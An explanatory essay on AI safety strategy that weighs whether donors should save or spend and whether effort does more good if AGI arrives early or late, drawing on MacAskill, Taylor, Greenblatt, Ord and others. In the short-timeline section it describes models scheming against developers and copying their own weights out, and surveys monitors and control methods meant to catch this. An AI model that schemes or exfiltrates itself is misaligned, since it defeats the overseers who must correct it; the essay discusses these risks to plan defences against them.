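Zvi Mowshowitz rejects MacAskill's view outright, in remarks that a commenter quotes under Carol N's essay. He thinks that by the time donors spend the money, humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. Based on the first possibility alone, he could reject waiting for a tenfold return only if he put the chance that the money will still be usable below 10%. His stronger point is that even if the money is still usable, extra research may be worth little.

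Carol N thinks the two men also differ in what they value. MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, the future could be anywhere from mediocre to extraordinarily good, so improving it may matter more than preventing extinction. A donor with that aim may find better opportunities during the intelligence explosion. This is a much weaker reason to save money meant for preventing an AI takeover.

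### How other donors' money changes the answer

Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to the donor's share of all philanthropic funding. In her example, a donor has $1 billion, which is half of this year's total. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, because they hold AI shares too. The donor's money will then be 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

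With Cook's returns exponent of 0.3, the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as total funding rises. The next table uses that exponent with the same tenfold return, 50% chance and unchanged price.

| Safety funding when the donor spends, compared with now | Good done by a saved dollar, compared with a dollar spent now |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 times | Equal |
| 50 times | 0.3 times |
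| 500 times | 0.06 times |

At these odds, a tenfold return therefore gives the donor no advantage if everyone else earns it too and the field's funding grows tenfold. Cheaper research helps less than in the earlier calculation because everyone's money buys more. If the price of research fell by 90%, the figures in the last column would only double.

Carol N's example corresponds to the bottom row, which is too pessimistic because many of these donors will support other causes. If a tenth of the trillion dollars went to AI safety, the field's funding would grow 50-fold, and waiting would still be the worse choice.

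Donors may also give much more slowly than she expects. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, estimates that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's donors have perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets. He considers spending 10% of this a year plausible but highly uncertain. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, points out that wealthy people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5% a year. At that rate, they would give $4 billion to $6 billion a year instead of $40 billion, and waiting would look much better. But Reich thinks donors who expect AGI to bring abundance should give quickly, because fewer causes may need charity afterwards.

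A donor who saves her money may also never give it away. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that her values may change during a long wait, and suggest that she could irrevocably hand the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. An ordinary American private foundation would not suit MacAskill's 5% estimate, because it has to pay out about 5% every year. A donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor her tax relief immediately, has no such requirement. Reich fears that newly rich AI employees will leave money in these funds indefinitely. Berger is less worried, because the funds pay out around 20% a year on average, though Reich notes that some funds can pay out nothing even when the average is high.

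### Work that cannot wait

Some work takes years no matter how much money or AI labour is available. Cotra recommends starting with whatever AI will be least able to speed up. One example is physical infrastructure, including stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment. A commenter on Carol N's essay adds pilot factories and trials of crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions. The commenter also argues that the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will rise as AGI approaches.

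Cotra's other main example is social consensus. Years might pass before officials readily consider an American–Chinese treaty to slow AI and direct computing power towards safety. AI could help draft the terms, but she expects people from both countries would still have to meet and agree.

Organisations also need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. In 2029, an AI evaluator founded in 2026 could show officials a three-year record, which no amount of money could give an evaluator founded that year. Early grants also shape what later donors can fund. A new foundation with billions to spend will at first have to choose mainly among existing organisations, and Carol N adds that it can learn from evaluations of earlier grants.

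A donor who waits until 2029 will have missed the 2028 American election. Carol N thinks it would be extremely valuable to have wise leaders in the American government during the intelligence explosion. But she expected spending on the 2026 election to reach $20 billion, so an extra $100 million would have added only 0.5%.

She also objects to the kind of spending MacAskill has in mind. Giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds to her much like letting AI take over, and she would rather spend the money while people still have power. This is a serious objection to handing an aligned AI a whole foundation, as MacAskill suggests a donor might do, but a weaker objection to buying AI labour for projects that people choose and check.

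MacAskill's exception for preparatory spending covers many of these examples. Carol N replies that ordinary grants serve much the same purpose, because they create organisations and teach donors what works. If she is right, much of what MacAskill would call ordinary giving belongs in his exception, and 5% by the end of 2029 is too low.

### Whether early research adds to later research or multiplies it

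The case for waiting also depends on what today's human research will be worth once AI does most of the research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two models. In the additive one, total research is the sum of what humans and AI each produce. In the multiplicative one, people direct and judge the AI's work, so their understanding determines how much useful research each unit of AI labour produces.

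Suppose the field will do 10 units of human research before AI takes over, and extra funding would raise this to 15:

- **Additive:** If AI later contributes 1,000 units, the total rises from 1,010 to 1,015, or 0.5%.
- **Multiplicative:** If the field later has 100 units of AI labour, the total rises from 10 × 100 = 1,000 to 15 × 100 = 1,500, or 50%.

Early work can still be valuable in the additive model, because AI may not arrive in time or may be poor at the task. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a topic and a 50% chance that it will do none, early research keeps about half its value.

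The models also give different advice about saving. If a funder spends a share x of her fund on human research now and the rest grows G times, then at unchanged prices she gets

additive: x + G(1 − x)

multiplicative: x × G(1 − x)

In the additive model, she should save everything if G is greater than 1. In the multiplicative model, she should spend half now whatever G is, whether the return is twofold or a hundredfold.

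That even split assumes the funder pays for all the human research and all the AI labour. The table shows how the multiplicative result changes when she doesn't. It measures existing human research relative to the amount her whole fund could buy now, and companies' AI labour relative to the amount it could buy later.

| Human research already done | AI labour that companies supply for safety | Best share to spend now |
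|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| Half of what the fund could buy | None | 25% |
| Half of what the fund could buy | As much as the fund could buy | 75% |

If companies keep their promises to use AI labour for safety research, human understanding will be scarcer than AI labour, and philanthropists should pay for more of that understanding now. They have a better reason to save money for AI labour if Cotra is right that companies will assign very little of it to safety.

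The multiplicative model may not hold for long. One commenter on the post expects human supervision of research to be a bottleneck only briefly, and would rather work on making more powerful AI researchers safe to use. Another commenter has to be close to knowing the answer already for a language model to be useful, because otherwise a convincing mistake could go unnoticed. That experience fits the multiplicative model, but the commenter is unsure whether it will hold for later language models.

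## Whether effort does more good if AGI comes early or late

A donor who saves money to buy AI labour is betting that AGI will come late enough for the money to grow. To judge that bet, she needs to know how likely a late date is and how much good her effort would do if AGI did come late. The second quantity is her leverage, the good that a unit of effort does if AGI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. The two multiply:

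expected good = chance that AGI arrives at that time × leverage at that time

Colbourn's rule uses only the probability of early AGI, but the better choice also depends on leverage. At a 10% chance of early AGI, work that helps only if AGI comes early is still the better choice if it has more than nine times the leverage of work that helps only if AGI comes late. At a 50% chance, any advantage in leverage is enough.

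### Why effort may do more good if AGI comes early

If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them matters more. Cotton-Barratt turned this into a formula in 2015. He assumed that doubling the total work on a problem always adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth half as much if the field will have done twice as much in total by the time AGI arrives. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years ("early") with AI that arrives in the following 50 ("late"):

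value of work on the early case ÷ value of work on the late case = (how likely early is, relative to late) × (how relevant today's work is to early, relative to late) × (total work on late ÷ total work on early)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, estimated the three ratios. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these medians, work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. Their estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the product falls to about 0.5, which favours the late case.

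The figure of 10 can be checked against the field's recent growth. If its staff keep growing by 40% a year, the total work done since the start of 2022 will be about 17 times as large by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027. If growth slows to 20% a year, the ratio is six or seven. Neglect is therefore a good reason to expect higher leverage in the next year or two, if returns fall as fast as Cotton-Barratt assumed.

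Cotton-Barratt's formula leaves out the people that today's work attracts to the field. In a second version, he assumed that 1% more work now increases all later work by 1%. The final size of the field then cancels out, and the amount of work already done on each problem matters instead. The researchers' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on the late case is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. He chose the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

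Shorter forecasts have since changed the first number. On Ord's forecast, transformative AI is more likely in the next 20 years than in the 50 after that, so both versions would now favour the early case if the other estimates still held. But most of today's disagreement is about whether to prepare for 2027, 2035 or 2045, all of which are within 20 years.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for the earliest dates in a comment on *Broad timelines*, Ord's essay on planning for an uncertain date. He gave AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Most of the field's skilled workers, he concluded, should focus on short timelines. Besides neglect, he gave three reasons for higher leverage:

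- It is easier to design a plan for a world that will have changed little.
- Short timelines are riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher.
- People think more practically about a concrete, nearby problem than about a distant one.

He also expected work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AGI came late. His probabilities matter as much as these reasons, and they are not very stable. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 a bit below 30%, almost double his previous estimate.

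In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord agrees that work aimed at early AGI is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects the advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that if the overall chance of catastrophe is low, much of that risk probably comes from AGI arriving unusually early. For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of coming early, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance of coming late, with a 5% risk. The early case then contributes 12 percentage points of risk, more than three-quarters of the total, and the late case contributes 3.5. These figures don't measure how much of the risk anyone can remove.

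Expecting AGI too early is also an easier mistake to correct than expecting it too late. Someone who prepares for AGI to arrive in 2028 can make a new plan if there is no sign of it by 2029, but someone who prepares for 2040 cannot go back and prepare sooner if it arrives in 2028. Delaney notes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years and cannot be rushed at the end.

### Why effort may do more good if AGI comes late

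One of Delaney's reasons for focusing on later dates is that many people working on AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years than they do now. Another is that some of their work has to be done in sequence, which might be true of an international agreement. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may also expect a later administration to be more receptive.

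His other two reasons depend on more contested views. If catastrophe is very likely in general, humanity may survive mostly in worlds where AGI comes late, so effort may do more good there. And if most of the value at stake lies in an exceptionally good future, people may need the extra time to achieve one.

Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early dates a bit stronger. He suggests acting as though AGI will arrive at roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, with the probability spread evenly between those years, that date is 2035. He admits that planning around a single date is very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across every possible date.

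Neglect may be a reason to focus on late AGI as well as early AGI. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (kokotajlod, 2020) asked forum users how to weigh these points. One answer was that AI safety may also be neglected on very long timelines. AGI might come late because AI research had stalled for years, and by then people might have dismissed safety researchers as doomsayers and stopped funding them. Another answer, like Cook and Corlouer's model, gives less weight to late dates because some other disaster could come first.

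### Three dates for the automation of AI research

The most detailed estimate of leverage is in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very probably one of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The United States or China, about equally likely |
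| The world at the time | Much like today's, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI | Has had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's | AI has long been part of the economy |
| Progress after automation | Very fast, mainly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

They expect progress after AGI to be slower if AGI arrives later, partly because AI can improve through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AGI will arrive later and further progress will be slower. But progress could be abrupt if researchers are missing one insight and find it in 2045, because they would have far more chips to run it on than they have today.

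MacAskill and Taylor expect a lower risk of AI takeover on longer timelines, because slow progress gives governments more warning and more time to use human-level AI on the problem while people can still control it. The one good reason they see to doubt this is that today's models may be unusually easy to align, because they learn from human writing and pick up a detailed understanding of human values. A later kind of AI might lack this advantage.

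### What the future is worth without a takeover

MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways of doing good. One is to reduce the chance of an AI takeover. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

good from reducing takeover risk = fall in risk × value of the future without a takeover

good from improving the future = rise in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

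Most discussions of leverage consider only the fall in risk. But a researcher who prevents a takeover in 2027 saves whatever future would have followed, and that could be a dictatorship. MacAskill and Taylor therefore estimate how likely a future without a takeover is to be close to the best possible one. Each of them multiplies four probabilities:

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
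|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting well and bargaining well with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
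| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Each probability assumes success in the rows above it. Values are "good enough" if they would lead people to the best values after careful reflection.

The bottom row is recomputed from the other four. The one important difference from the published note is for 2045, where Taylor's figures multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. By her estimates, a future without a takeover is then worth about 75% more in the 2035 world than in the 2045 world, not 93% more. The order of the three dates stays the same.

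The published ratios for 2035 against 2027 are 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. This means a person has more leverage in the 2027 world only if they can cut takeover risk there by at least 29% more than in the 2035 world by Taylor's estimate, or 54% more by MacAskill's.

Taylor's reasoning for the top row shows why neither early nor late dates come out best. In the 2027 world, she gives the United States an 85% chance of getting far enough ahead in AI to dominate other countries, and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 22% if the United States dominates and about 50% if China does, for a total of 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50% = 24%. In the 2045 world, the risk if the United States dominates is only 7%, because the world is better prepared and progress is slower. But China now has a 50% chance of dominating and the United States only 35%, so China accounts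 for nearly all of the risk.

The two agree on 2035 for somewhat different reasons. Taylor's value for 2045 is low mainly because she expects people to reflect and bargain less well as AI spreads persuasive but harmful ideas. MacAskill's estimate for that row hardly falls between 2035 and 2045, and he says he is particularly unsure of it. His value for 2045 is low mainly because he expects fewer people with good enough values to hold power. Both name concentrated power as the main problem with early dates, but the top row accounts for only a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2035. Some of the effect is probably in the third row, since 100 people could hold power without it counting as extreme concentration under their definition.

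MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in these numbers. They call several of them "illegible guesses" and consider their own simplifying assumptions too strong. They first expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, but changed their minds after considering China's growing influence. They write that 2027 could easily have come out highest if they had made the estimates on a different day or with a slightly different model. A reader who doubts that Chinese leadership would make the future much worse has far less reason to rank 2045 below 2035. Their method is more useful than their ratios because it shows that a person who can reduce risk most if AGI comes early doesn't necessarily do the most good in that case.

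### Different dates for workers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor think effort to prevent an AI takeover probably does the most good if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Researchers and policy staff who already know the subject should focus on the early part of that range, because if AGI is near, the field will be short of skilled people and have no time to train more.

Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, but a funder with nine years can build up organisations gradually and may later be able to hire human-level AI researchers. The field's resources would also have longer to grow. MacAskill and Taylor cite past growth of 10 to 25% a year in the effective altruism community, a rate that would bring it to two to six times its size in eight years. But governments and other donors would also have had longer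 to act, leaving fewer good opportunities.

For work on improving a future without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on AGI arriving more than ten years from now, such as in 2045. This is their least secure conclusion. They don't know whether people could improve the future more if AGI comes early or late, so the recommendation rests on humanity being more likely to avoid a takeover if it comes late. If a later date cut takeover risk from 40% to 20%, the chance of avoiding one would rise from 60% to 80%, and leverage would rise by only a third. A modest loss of influence could cancel that gain. The field has close ties to today's leading AI companies, and MacAskill and Taylor expect it to have less access if a government or a Chinese company takes the lead.

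These recommendations are about leverage, so each person still has to multiply by probability. Suppose a researcher gives the 2027 world a 20% chance and the 2035 world a 40% chance. She can prepare for only one of them, and she could cut takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points in the first or by 1 point in the second. If we count the value of the future as 1 in the 2027 world and use Taylor's ratio for 2035, her expected good is:

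2027: 0.20 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.30

2035: 0.40 × 1 × 1.29 = 0.52

She has more leverage in the early world (1.5 against 1.29) but does more good by preparing for the middle one, because it is twice as likely. Preparing for the early world would do more good only if she could cut its risk by about 2.6 points, or 3.1 on MacAskill's ratio. If she thought the two worlds equally likely, preparing for the early one would do more good on Taylor's ratio and roughly the same on MacAskill's. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends heavily on his high probability of early automation.

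How much good someone can do if AGI comes early also depends on how much time is left. MacAskill and Taylor published their note 23 months before the end of 2027, and in December 2026 about 13 months remain. A researcher who started an 18-month project when the note came out could finish it before the end of 2027, but one who starts now could not. Leverage if AGI comes early can therefore be high for someone ready to act and zero for someone still training.

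### Counting important decisions instead of arrival dates

AGI's arrival need not be the moment when effort matters most. tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, proposes a timeline of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come before AGI and some after. Greenblatt has endorsed rough figures for this, which are noticeably later than his dates for automated AI research. tlevin then multiplies them by a guess at leverage:

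| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Before the weighting, only 15% of what matters happens before 2029. After it, the same period has the largest share.

tlevin applies the figures to someone considering a master's degree in public policy during 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. Without the leverage column, the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, and taking a job immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, so she should study. With it, the job scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and she should start work.

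The leverage figures are very uncertain. tlevin adapted them from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. But the exact figure hardly matters in this example, because the job does more good than the degree as long as leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as high as in the next two periods. It matters more if the degree keeps its value permanently and work after 2036 has normal leverage, because the multiplier would then have to be above about 2.3 for the job to do more good.

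A larger problem is that the reasons for the multiplier are about worlds where AGI arrives early. *Timelines to what?* applies the multiplier to every important decision before 2029, even in worlds where AGI arrives in 2040. A law passed in 2028 might matter a great deal in such a world, but Greenblatt's reason for expecting unusually few people to work on it would not apply.

### Whether high risk raises or lowers leverage

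Greenblatt thinks effort usually does more good in riskier worlds. One reason to agree is that a 5% chance of AI takeover can't be cut by ten percentage points. But a 99% chance may mean that hardly anything helps.

The S-shaped curve that Cook and Corlouer use for the chance of success includes both effects. If p is the chance of a takeover, a small improvement in preparedness lowers p by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%.

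| Takeover risk if AGI is early | Takeover risk if AGI is late | Leverage if early ÷ leverage if late |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 60% | 45% | 0.97 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.23 |

An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree that early AGI is more dangerous but disagree about where effort does more good. The optimist in the top row would focus on the early world, because that is where the outcome is in doubt. The pessimist in the bottom row considers the early world nearly lost and would focus on the late one. The middle row uses elifland's 2022 estimates, which give no real reason to prefer either world.

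In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could turn out many different ways and that extra effort is most valuable when the outcome is this open. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans for situations with progressively less willingness to deal with the danger, and estimates that the risk of takeover ranges from 7% to 75%. He would put most effort into the third and fourth plans rather than the fifth, where the risk is highest because almost nobody is trying to reduce it.

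The curve may exaggerate these differences, because most of them disappear when the difficulty of alignment is uncertain. In that case, how neglected a project is and how much time there is to finish it are better guides to where to put effort.

### Whether work for early dates keeps its value

Focusing on early AGI loses little if the work is still useful when AGI comes late. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at early AGI usually carries over well to that case, while work aimed at late AGI carries over less well if AGI comes early. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, because researchers who prepare for AGI in 2027 can move on to other problems if it doesn't come. They also warn that not all work aimed at late AGI can be put off without loss.

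Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of coming early. One project is designed for early AGI and another for late AGI, and each would do 10 units of good if AGI comes when its design assumes. The late project keeps 20% of its value if AGI comes early, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The early project's expected value is only 3 if it would do no good when AGI comes late. But if it keeps more than about two-thirds of its value in that case, it is the better choice, even though AGI will probably come late.

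How much value safety research keeps over time depends on the kind of work. At the decay rates in Cook and Corlouer's models, ordinary safety research finished at the end of 2026 would still have about three-quarters of its value at the end of 2035, while last-minute work on current systems would have about 1%. The 1% figure may be too low for a researcher's whole contribution, because she also gains skills and trains colleagues. Even so, someone relying on Greenblatt's argument has good reason to choose longer-lasting work, such as finding out how models come to deceive people, over building a safeguard for one company's current model.

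In *Broad timelines*, Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote it, and that by 2035 the core technology and the leading companies may both have changed again. Such changes would most hurt plans built around today's companies. He also shares Cotton-Barratt's worry that the field will lose credibility if AGI comes late. Greenblatt, however, expects work aimed at early AGI to do little harm if AGI comes late. This is more plausible for technical research than for a campaign that has told the public to expect AGI by 2028.

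Work meant for late AGI can sometimes also help if AGI comes early. In tlevin's example, a student who finishes her degree in 2028 can use it whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2036, so the degree comes too late only if the most important decisions are made before she graduates. Research aimed at a distant form of AI is riskier, because it may address the wrong technology as well as arrive too late. Greenblatt's asymmetry therefore holds better for technical research than for training. It doesn't apply to a treaty or a new research field that takes ten years to build, because a planner who starts only after AGI has failed to come early will have lost some of those years.

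## What the field would fund under short, long and uncertain timelines

If AGI were three years away, the AI safety field would mainly fund work that AI companies and governments could use immediately. If it were thirty years away, the field could train students and start new areas of research. Most forecasters now think both cases are possible, so the harder question is how to divide money and people between the two cases.

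### Priorities if AGI is a few years away

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What’s the short timeline plan?*, imagines that an AI company tells him it will build AGI by 2027, will follow his plan, and will accept a delay of at most three months. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, assumes that neither alignment research nor government policy will change much in that time. His plan has two minimum goals:

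- Nobody can steal the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the model cannot copy itself out.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up research is not successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers.

If the company meets both goals, it can use that AI to work out how to make the next one safe. Hobbhahn's first priorities are therefore things a company could do with roughly the methods it already has:

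- keep models reasoning in text that people can read, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes ones five times as expensive
- build monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions, with a full team for this at every company
- develop control methods, which limit the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause some
- find out when and why models scheme, for example by searching 100 million real responses for signs of it
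- improve tests of models' abilities and tendencies
- strengthen computer and physical security

He ranks interpretability and other fundamental research lower because he considers it too risky to wait for that research with two or three years left. His plan still includes some slow work, because he suspects that some security measures take years to develop and a company would have to start on them long before it felt any need for them.

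One commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that it leaves most of the work to companies, and sketched a plan for governments. The field would show officials what dangerous models can do and train people to explain the risks to senior policymakers. It would also help governments detect and respond to emergencies, and prepare detailed proposals in case governments suddenly became more concerned. Companies far behind the leader would need a plan too, such as merging with it or jointly pressing the government to act.

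In a review of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens also favours political work. He ranks talking to policymakers and drafting legislation as the top two projects on AI risk. He would like someone to work out how to enforce a pause, including which warning signs should trigger it and what companies would have to do before resuming training.

In December 2022, Simeon Campos, who works on AI governance, compared priorities if AGI arrives before 2030 with priorities if it arrives later. He gave each piece of advice a percentage to show how confident he was that it matters more in one case than in the other.

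| If AGI comes before 2030 | If AGI comes after 2030 |
|---|---|
| Encourage AI companies to take security and safety seriously (85%) | Build the wider community (90%) |
| Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%) | Build an AI safety community in China (80%) |
| Be wary of coordination efforts that involve many parties (80%) | Work with national governments (65%) |
| Improve how AI companies govern themselves (75%) | |
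| Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public (60%) | |

Campos favoured focusing on companies if AGI came early, because only about 15 were likely to build it by 2030 and because governments usually take years to act. A commenter replied that governments would be central anyway, as they are with cyber weapons built by private contractors. The White House accord of September 2026 partly supports this reply, though it leaves much of the work to the companies.

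Campos's advice about publicity is out of date because he limited it to a time when governments knew little about AGI. He feared that publicity would persuade them to join the race.

He also thought funders should take more risks if AGI is near. Waiting two years for better founders for an organisation uses up a quarter of the available time if AGI is eight years away, but only a tenth if it is twenty years away. One commenter worried that such gambles look good only to people who are too sure of an early date, because a bad organisation can go on doing harm if AGI comes late. This is a good reason to avoid gambles that could damage the field, but a weaker reason to avoid ones that would only waste money.

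### Priorities if AGI is decades away

MacAskill and Taylor's note for Forethought lists several kinds of work that do more good if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. One is recruiting school and university students, who need time to train. Another is supporting candidates for state legislatures or junior national offices, who may use those jobs to reach more powerful ones. A third is developing AI safety work in China, which takes years and will matter more if Chinese companies catch up. Campos adds that the field should not present AI governance as a contest between China and the United States, because Chinese developers might then see safety as something Americans are trying to impose on them.

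Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that some people should work on AGI that is 20 or even 50 years away. He thinks that AGI probably needs several important new ideas, that few people are capable of having them, and that many of them must come one after another. More computing power would not remove this bottleneck. He also thinks nobody will solve alignment within five years, so he argues that people who cannot help if AGI comes that soon should stop worrying about it and do work that would be useful if it comes later.

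AI's recent results in mathematics are some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's forecast. For example, an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But Ord notes that AI has not yet shown it can invent a new area of mathematics, which is closer to what Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

Benson-Tilsen's second argument holds even if everyone is right to expect AGI soon. If ten funders rank thirty projects the same way, and each can afford three and picks the top three, those projects get ten grants each and the other 27 get none. With diminishing returns, the tenth grant to the best project may do less good than the first grant to the fourth-best. This hurts slow projects most, because they rank low on everyone's list. Researchers then stop proposing them, and funders see few good ones to support. Each funder can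 avoid this by checking what the others already fund.

Theoretical research may also be useful if AGI comes early. Nesov, in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that capable AI systems could continue even a very incomplete research agenda. Hobbhahn considers having researchers write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out, instead of doing many experiments themselves. This makes theory a better hedge than recruiting students, since AI cannot finish training them. But the hedge works only if developers can trust the AI and choose to use it this way.

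### Planning for a wide range of dates

In March 2026 Ord argued that most people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of deciding whether AGI will come early or late. He divided Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of AGI during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would still have a 65% chance of being wrong.

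The world could also change a great deal between those terms. Ord suggests that by 2035 the technology and the leading companies could be different, China might have built its own advanced chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and AI might have pushed unemployment above 10%. He therefore advises the field to consider policies that could not succeed today, and to be less willing to compromise its values to please the people who currently run companies and governments.

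Ord thinks the field probably undervalues long-payoff work, which yields most of its benefit only after five years or more. His examples are:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- building a movement
- writing a book
- foundational research
- completing a doctorate
- making a major career change
- rising through a government or another large organisation
- training promising students

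Such work can grow far beyond its founders' efforts. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. These examples show what is possible, but they don't show how often such projects succeed, because most failed ones are forgotten.

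Ord uses the example of writing a book to show that an uncertain deadline may matter little. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to having a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

The loss is larger if most of the book's influence comes later. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives at 20% within five years and about 50% within twelve. If the book's influence is spread evenly over years six to fifteen and ends when transformative AI arrives, the book keeps only about 60% of its value. That loss is still modest compared with the difference in value between a good project and a poor one.

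Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He acknowledges that the neglect of urgent work sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project will finish too late.

For governments, he compares AGI to a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. A town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. A mayor who planned only for the more convenient date would be reckless. The table applies the same reasoning to the AI safety field.

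| | AGI probably within five years | AGI probably decades away | Wide uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical research** | Monitoring, control and tests for scheming | Basic theory, including for AI unlike today's | Mostly work on current models, with steady funding for theory |
| **AI companies** | Safety staff and security at today's leaders | Standards that any future leader could adopt | Both, without relying on one company |
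| **Governments** | Emergency plans, draft laws and a slowdown | Treaties and political careers | Emergency plans now, while treaty work begins |
| **People** | Experienced staff who can start immediately | Students and founders of new fields | Different people prepare for different dates |
| **China** | Direct talks about urgent risks | A large Chinese safety community | Talks now and gradual support for researchers |

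### What the field supports now

Ord believes that the world as a whole does too little to prepare for early AGI, while the AI safety field may do too much. He is less sure of the second claim because it is hard to know everything the field is working on.

Dickens reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the field. The summary of his review describes much current safety work as most useful if AGI is more than 15 years away. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that three people research AI governance for every one who advocates for particular policies. He argues that research works best when there is plenty of time, because a consensus on policy might take ten or twenty years of reports. But he did not seriously try to measure how much work of each kind the field does.

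Part of the disagreement may be about how to classify projects. A paper on how to govern AI in 2028 has an urgent subject, but it may not influence any law until 2035. Ord could count it as preparation for early AGI, while Dickens could count it as work that has its effect late.

The available data settle only parts of the question. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) sorts organisations by subject and estimates the staff of each. Adding up its entries gives these totals:

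| Type of organisation | Staff |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Tests of AI models | 100 |
| Theory, including the mathematics of goal-directed systems | 12 |
| Advocacy | 79 |

Theory has about 2% of the field's roughly 600 technical staff, which supports Benson-Tilsen's worry that slow work gets little backing. Advocacy organisations have only about a sixth of the non-technical staff, which supports Dickens's view. Both figures are rough because the analysis puts each organisation in a single category, although many do several kinds of work. It also lists at least 33 people at groups focused on China, but the actual number is higher.

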